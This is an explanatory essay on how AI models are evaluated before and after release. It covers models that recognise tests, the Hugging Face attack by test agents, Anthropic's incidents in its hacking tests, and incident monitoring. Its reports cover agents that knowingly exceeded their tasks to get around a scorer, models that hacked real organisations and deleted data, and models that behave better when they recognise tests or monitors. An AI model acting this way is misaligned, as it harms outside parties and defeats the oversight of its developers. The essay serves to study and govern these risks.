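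In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to first agree with the people concerned on what problem the system is meant to solve, and to estimate what would happen without the evaluation. Red teaming, a deliberate search for failures, then shows what can go wrong, and field testing shows how much does go wrong in regular use. *Reality Check* is a position paper, so it relies more on argument than on a record of field tests that predicted harm. Field testing also exposes people to the system, so somebody has to decide beforehand that the system is safe enough to test.

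### Models that recognise a test

Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but language models can often recognise a test without anyone having set out to teach them. The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness.

Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a model can recognize a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls them unprompted and prompted. The unprompted measure counts how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or its answer, that it may be in a test. For the prompted measure, researchers show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether the conversation came from a test or from real use.

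The unprompted count is probably too low, since a model can notice a test without writing that down. The prompted score is probably too high as a guide to ordinary behaviour, because the question itself suggests to the model that it may be in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) treat the prompted score as an upper limit, but add that this holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

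In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by the area under the curve, which here means the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Li and colleagues report that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor.

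Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including some from tests that developers now use before release. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is not good evidence of a trend, because the transcripts differed and they chose the most revealing questions for each model separately.

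They also found that every model they compared judged real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. This exposes a flaw in the usual method, because a study's ranking of models can depend on which company's products its real conversations come from.

The gap between tests and real use looks far wider in figures from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. In every group of standard tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of transcripts from real ChatGPT use. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Alignment tests look for deception, sabotage and similar conduct. Without being asked, the model reasoned about being in an alignment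 test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Some newer models show enough awareness of being tested to undermine the tests. The independent evaluator Apollo Research had early access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo concluded, as the publication Transformer reported, that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about the model's alignment. OpenAI likewise accepts, in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue any assessment of one frontier model because of such awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more often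 than earlier models.

The increase is not universal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) finds that the Beam model voices awareness of being tested at similar rates in safety tests and in real use. The exception is tests designed to trick the model into breaking its rules, where a developer may want it to notice the trick. But this comparison counts only awareness that the model puts into words.

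### What recognition does to the evidence

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers asked 20 models from 13 families of developers about going to war, with and without a sentence saying that this was an alignment test. All 20 were less willing to start a war when they saw the sentence. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. The experiment shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can change its answers, but not how often this happens in practice, since few real tests include such an explicit statement.

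Suppose a regulator thinks Larch is equally likely to be safe or to have a dangerous tendency. A safe model always passes the regulator's test, and the test catches the tendency 90% of the time, provided Larch does not recognise the test. A pass then raises the probability that Larch is safe from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

Now suppose that a dangerous Larch recognises the test 95% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will pass with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5%, almost as often as a safe model. A pass then raises the probability that Larch is safe to only 1/(1 + 0.955), or about 51%. If the dangerous model recognised half of the tests, a pass would raise it to about 65%. More tests of the same kind would add little, since Larch would tend to recognise those as well.

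When a model knows it is being tested, a fail is more informative than a pass, because a model that misbehaves even while trying to behave well is cause for worry. But Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave in a test because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake. Tests of ability are also less reliable when a model knows it is being evaluated, since it may underperform on purpose or exploit that knowledge to score too high.

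The second calculation assumes the worst about Larch's conduct, which the measurements of awareness don't establish. Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell a test from real use when asked, but not whether models consider the question without being asked and act on the answer. The chance that a test misleads depends on both. Until someone can measure the second well, a cautious regulator should give a clean result from an easily recognised test much less weight than its score suggests.

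### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They take conversations that people had with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new, unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model counts each type of misbehaviour in these replies and looks for previously unseen types. The counts serve as a forecast. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare it with the forecast.

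The method uses inputs that people really typed, in roughly the proportions in which they typed them, and these inputs contain few signs of a test. In simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Rates in the standard alignment tests were much further from those in real use on every measure.

Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about which tools the model had used. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method tests models on prompts that had caused trouble before, and covers only forbidden content.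 Where the researchers could compare the two, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older method 54%, little better than guessing. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation came closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where rates had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories. Large changes are the most important to anticipate when deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

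The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real service, and calculate that without those differences the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Their best success involved the same behaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI was not tracking it at the time, but the method found it when the researchers later tested that model.

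These results come from a company studying its own products, and they cover only part of its traffic. The researchers left out business customers, firms that reach the models through their own software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let their data be used. If Larch's developer made the same exclusions, the forecast would not cover the hospital group.

Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts without a company's records. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to an independent auditor, but the developer still has much better evidence.

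Agents are harder to test this way because their behavior depends on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's internal coding agents by having a second model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a judge mistook the simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these resources, the rate was only 11.6%.

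Old conversations cannot contain situations that no earlier model has met, and a sample of them can easily miss a rare failure. OpenAI therefore considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks. These are also the tests that models recognise most easily. The AI Security Institute thinks some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because a request to do something that nobody yet trusts a model to do is good evidence of a test.

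Developers can narrow the gap between test results and real use by turning each failure in use into a new test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff did this after limited internal use of a model revealed behaviour that its tests had missed. It also reports that improving the model on the new tests made it safer when staff resumed using it. But developers can write these tests only after failures occur, and the first people to use a new kind of system encounter those failures.

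## Harm before release: internal use and tests that reach real systems

In 2026, several models broke into the computers of unrelated organisations while their developers were still testing them. But people who argue for testing before release usually assume that a model poses no risk to anyone outside the company until customers can use it. A regulator who wants to act earlier needs to know how such harm arises and which unreleased models can cause it.

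### Theft, misuse by staff and autonomous action

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, a year and a half before most of these break-ins became public. METR accepts that testing before sale suits cars and toys, but argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public even if its developer only possesses it or uses it in-house.

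One danger is that someone steals Larch's weights and misuses the model or builds on it. Tests of how Larch treats customers do little to prevent that. METR adds that the risk of theft is unusually hard to end. The developer can end the risk from customers by withdrawing the model, and the risk from internal use by telling staff to stop using it. But even if the developer stops training the model, the weights still exist and can be stolen.

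Employees may also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. A safety check done after staff start using Larch comes too late to stop them. Finally, the model may act on goals that nobody intended. METR suggested that agents working with little supervision might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help them. Such behaviour could begin during training, before any formal evaluation.

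In 2025 METR offered these as possibilities and cited no incidents. It compared powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strict security long before anyone uses them. It recommended that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, and test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommended that they secure the weights, monitor internal use, disclose their safety policies and protect whistleblowers. METR still thought testing before public release was probably necessary, because it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime.

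### Internal use that grows by degrees

A company that promises to test before "widespread internal use" has to know when that use begins, but Kwon and Casper argue that there may be no such moment. In January, three engineers might ask Larch to look for bugs. By March it might be writing code that a colleague checks, and by June it might be able to change the code directly and start training runs. The company would have come to depend on Larch without ever launching it, so a rule that requires a check before launch would never have applied.

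Larch itself may also change during those months. A product sold to customers has to stay fairly stable, because their software depends on it. Inside the company, engineers can retrain the model on the company's own code, connect it to other models and make specialised copies. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can judge each of these changes too small to require a new assessment even if together they make the model much more capable. Quarterly reviews would eventually cover these changes, but their summaries would already be out of date.

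Outsiders have little chance of noticing how a company uses its AI models internally, and regulators learn about this use mainly from the company. Laws differ on whether they cover internal use, and the American state laws that mention "extensive" internal use don't define the term.

Gradual change can defeat a company's own controls too, as it did in the internal trial that led OpenAI to turn failures into new tests. The model worked around a security scanner and openly told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. In this case staff could see the problem and stop it before the model went on sale, which is an advantage of trying a model internally first.

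### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data proving it got in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the tests could show the full risk. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another.

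Some of the tasks were mistakenly made impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board on a system the agents shared, and more than 50 were using it within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began on 11 July and involved about 700 of them.

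The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a general way to produce the flags, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company largely to get around this check, which, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

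Most of this activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains why OpenAI missed the attack. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and on training runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest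 work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and took data from them. They also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and that intrusion continued after 13 July. The full damage is less well documented than the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates and topics of the investigation, which excluded the extent of the intrusion and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from cases marked in the report. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking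 incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the count of 700 agents.

### Simulations that were real

Anthropic's incidents reversed the problem of evaluation awareness: models attacked real organisations while reasoning that they were in a simulation.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth. An outside partner had built all the tests. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

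In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran that test from intermediate points, the model usually continued, so its stopping may have been luck. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abandon its task, then broke into outside systems. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

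Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after showing pieces of the evidence, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to judge the systems real than the model had been during the test. Stronger hints that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

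Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with one another, concealed evidence or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. But its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the original incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

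Such harm can also occur when evaluators give a model internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one such test. Evaluators have a good reason to allow access, since a sealed test provides less evidence of how a model behaves when connected, but doing so puts people outside the test at risk.

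These incidents show that METR's warning about autonomous action was right, although the agents were trying to pass tests and, as far as anyone has found, were not trying to escape or to gain power for its own sake. The incidents provide no evidence about theft of weights or misuse by staff. They also complicate METR's advice to test earlier, because the harm came from tests for dangerous abilities. Testing earlier gives an earlier warning, but if the model can get out, the harm could also happen earlier.

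### Pauses and reviews inside the companies

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored, and said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay.

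Despite these measures, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This time, the company's own monitors flagged the problem. On 23 October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

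OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the safety review that a model and its safeguards must pass before each move:

| Stage | Conditions | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No live internet during training; monitors track all activity by frontier models; a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt | Whether the model behaves as intended and monitors can detect unsafe actions |
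| Staff use | Access to the internet and company systems | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
| Public release | Outside customers can use the model | |

The review before staff use provides the checkpoint that Kwon and Casper found missing. For people outside the company who never become customers, it is the more important of the two reviews, because a model that passes it can reach the internet. The review cannot determine how much staff should later rely on the model, so monitoring has to continue. OpenAI says it has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they were not yet up to its standards, but the company itself writes those standards and decides whether a model meets them.

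Outside scrutiny is growing, but companies still choose whether to allow it. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks of access to its staff and records to investigate the company's incidents. It has also set security requirements for partners that test its models without safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

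### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by handing over little beyond public material and redacted messages.

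California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's general law against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which has no exemption for products still in development. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing endangers the public. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

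The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered the case on 23 November, when it was at an early stage, and the state's claims remain allegations. A win for California would show that existing law can cover harm done before release. But the state sued only after the attack, which was discovered because the agents broke into a company that noticed. The attorney general might never have learned of an internal failure with no outside victim.

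### Whether rules should reach research

Most research on AI models harms nobody, and Kwon and Casper warn that a rule covering all of it could discourage beneficial experiments. Security controls can also delay safety research. OpenAI's new security standards left many of its projects paused, and the company had to prioritize safety and alignment work to restart it. A university group could not easily afford similar controls.

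Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of how much harmless work a broad rule would cover. Its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious as the four known incidents. Those incidents consisted of seven test runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. A transcript in this smaller group was about 3,000 times as likely to contain a serious attack. The comparison is crude, because the first search missed some connected tests and either search may have missed attacks. Still, it suggests that the danger is concentrated in a small and recognisable part of research.

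Supporters of earlier rules can therefore reply that duties could begin when a model can reach outside systems, or when it becomes capable enough to do serious damage, rather than with all research or at release. A rule based on outside connections would exempt most experiments. But OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they had isolated their models, so a rule that applied only to intended connections would have missed both companies' incidents. The rule would have to apply whenever a model could get out, and it would still do nothing about theft of the weights by an intruder or an employee.

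A rule based on capability could cover theft as well. OpenAI adopted one as company policy in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". Such a rule helps only if someone measures the capability in time. On 7 August, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached that level in hacking.

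Kwon and Casper consider two further triggers. First, a duty could begin when a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. These conditions are good indicators of danger, but a regulator would usually have to trust the company's account of them. The second trigger is a limit on the total computation a model may use before someone assesses it. This would be easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

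OpenAI now favours duties that begin before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A narrower rule could require a developer to show that its test environment is securely isolated before it runs a model with strong hacking abilities and reduced safeguards. That would cover the kind of test that went wrong at both companies while leaving most university research unaffected. However, developers run hacking tests partly to find out how capable a model is, so they would have to treat a new model as dangerous until the results came in, or forecast its abilities from those of its predecessors, as METR recommended in 2025.

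## What monitoring after release can and cannot see

Suppose Larch sometimes misreads a table and tells doctors the wrong dose of a drug. For this fault to be corrected, a doctor has to use Larch to look up a dose, a computer has to log the exchange, and somebody has to recognise that the dose was wrong. That person then has to report the error, an engineer has to find its cause, and the developer or the hospital has to change the system or stop using it. If each of the five steps after the lookup succeeded only half the time, about 3% of such faults would lead to a correction.

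Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, asked practitioners what makes such monitoring difficult. They did the work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops with more than 200 people from government, industry and research, and they also reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories, which would apply to the hospital group as follows:

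| Category | What it checks | Example at the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Doses become less accurate after an update |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Larch stops responding during a night shift |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Doctors stop checking the answers |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A thief uses a stolen login to extract patient records |
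| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws and standards | The hospital fails to keep records the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Junior doctors across the country lose a skill |

Workshop participants talked more about human factors, while the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems work together. Participants also complained that monitoring has no trusted standards and that it is often unclear what to measure. The survey gathers opinions and published work, so it shows where practitioners see gaps but does not measure how much evidence they lose there.

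### Who holds the traces

Even when computers record everything, the people who need the records may not have them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information. Integration and usage information covers which products contain a model and which industries rely on it. Application usage information covers what people do with those products. Impact and incident information covers what happens to people as a result, including near misses.

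For the dosing fault, Larch's host, the maker of the hospital's software and the hospital would each hold one of these kinds of record, and connecting a patient's illness to the model takes all three. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to help link the records. They suggest that governments begin by asking companies for figures such as the volume of use by industry and region, the purposes of requests, and how often applications let a model use tools.

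The organisations have reasons not to share data. Logs may contain personal data, business customers expect confidentiality, and usage figures could show competitors where the profits are. As a precedent for sharing, payment companies in Britain give aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics. But chatbot conversations can be far more revealing than card payments, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom.

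Some traces never reach a log that anyone will examine. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned employees who use AI through personal accounts, where their employer can't see it. They also said it is hard to log a system whose parts run on many machines. An engineer might find Larch's answer in one log and the faulty table in another, with nothing linking the two.

### Finding patterns in millions of conversations

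A problem may be recorded but go unnoticed, because no team of people could read millions of conversations a day, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic built a system called Clio to analyse conversations with its assistant, Claude, in aggregate (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for the group, again without private details. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts can then browse thousands of groups, arranged under broader headings,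 without opening a conversation.

To test Clio, Anthropic made up 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio put them in the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. Anthropic conducted that audit itself, however, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, challenges Clio's privacy protection.

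Clio found a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce spam, and Anthropic banned it. Each request for search-engine keywords was harmless on its own, and the abuse could be recognised only because many accounts were asking about the same topic. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety filters, which flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it used Clio to look for problems it had not anticipated in its tests before release.

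To act against abusers, though, Anthropic has to relax some privacy protections. In safety investigations it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A company that kept every protection would learn how people generally use its product but could not stop the spammers.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of Clio. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It cannot establish what a user intended or did after closing the chat. Abuse may have occurred even if Clio finds no suspicious group. Some business customers have agreements that exclude their data, and if the hospital group had one, this kind of analysis would never find the dosing fault. Rao and colleagues add that deception by the model itself is difficult to detect,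 since a model that behaves better when it recognises a test might also do so when it recognises a monitor.

Companies rely on investigators to find rare and serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), one of these operations, linked to Iran, used Claude to help target American naval forces. Constantin's *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026) describes others involving spying and weapons software, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

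Tests before release can show whether a model can help with such work, but not who will ask for that help or what they will use it for. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It says it chose these cases because they were notable and new rather than typical, so they don't show how common misuse is. They also can't include operations that Anthropic failed to notice.

### Why incident counts are not rates

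Someone who recognises a problem still has to report it. Participants in the NIST workshops doubted that users would do so reliably, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. They also said that companies have little incentive to report their own incidents and that people often don't know where to send a report. Some laws now require certain reports, but much of the public evidence comes from volunteers who collect news stories for projects such as the AI Incident Database.

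California offers an unusual chance to check that database, because companies testing driverless cars there must report every collision to the state. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two records month by month between 2019 and early 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The two counts hardly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper also used each record to classify each month's risk, for example as rare or rapidly expanding, and the two classifications agreed little more often than they would by chance. If news reports track crashes on public roads this poorly, they are unlikely to track incidents in private conversations any better.

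Voluntary disclosure has a similar bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. A single research website supplied the largest block of its records. Companies with good disclosure programmes are also more visible than secretive ones, so ranking companies by these counts would make the more open ones look worse.

But even a complete count would not show whether a system was becoming more dangerous. Suppose people ask Larch 10 million medical questions in its first year, and 1,000 of the answers cause harm. People report 5% of these cases, or 50. In the second year there are 40 million questions and 2,000 harmful answers, and people report 10% of these cases, or 200, because newspapers have covered the subject. Reports have quadrupled and harmful answers have doubled, but the risk per question has halved, from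 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

An official judging whether the developer's safeguards are improving needs the risk per question, while one planning help for victims needs the total. Neither official can get the figure they need from the number of reports.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these quantities in a real case. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with Americans seeking support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. For a better estimate, they combined chatbot usage figures, OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI's measurements of how well successive models responded.

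By this estimate, conversations in which people sought such support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Chatbots became safer per conversation, as the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%, but the number of bad conversations still rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

These figures are rough. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that people use every chatbot the way they use ChatGPT, though character-based companions are popular with teenagers and may respond quite differently. OpenAI had measured responses to deliberately challenging conversations, so the share that went badly in ordinary use was probably lower. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In most of the remaining cases, the trend was too close to flat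 to classify.

The method Mengesha and colleagues used works less well for deliberate harm. Criminals do not disclose how many attacks they attempt, and failed attacks usually go unreported, so the researchers could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### What a valid rate needs

These cases lack a denominator, the number of times the harm could have happened. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often use data collected for regulators as if it were designed for comparing systems. American crash reports on automated driving, for example, don't include the distance driven, and several reports may describe the same crash. A company with more cars on the road will tend to have more reported crashes even if its cars are safer.

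To compare Larch's dosing errors with a rival's, an official would need the number of dosing questions each model answered, since the total number of conversations would include millions about recipes and homework. Both companies would also have to count the same things as errors and be equally likely to notice them. The official would need to know the kinds of hospital and patient involved, because questions in intensive care are harder than those in a travel clinic. Showing that Larch makes care safer would also require a fair comparison with doctors working without it.

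Most of this information belongs to the companies. Lin and colleagues warn that the organisation best able to calculate the rate may also have the most to gain from a low one. Outsiders could check Waymo's crash statistics, for example, only because the company published its mileage. Excluding companies would often make such work impossible, so Lin and colleagues recommend that companies disclose their definitions and methods and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can.

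### From a report to a correction

A report leads to a correction only if somebody finds the cause and has the power to fix it. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so an engineer may be unable to reproduce the failure. Responsibility may also be unclear. The fault in the hospital could lie in Larch, in the software around it or in the way the hospital stores its tables, and each organisation could reasonably ask another to investigate.

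Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies had monitored their systems and responded to failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse. They then used software to search the reports for words and other details suggesting that companies had met nine requirements, taken from the EU's AI and data protection laws and from NIST's voluntary guidance.

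Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 95% of the 480 incidents, while internal monitoring discovered only 24. In 77.1% of cases, the software found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI law describes. The system was nevertheless recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of cases, typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

The database probably omits faults that companies find early and repair quietly, so these percentages do not describe AI failures in general. Missing evidence of monitoring also does not prove a breach of the EU's AI law, because a news story may omit monitoring that took place, and many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the law in 2024.

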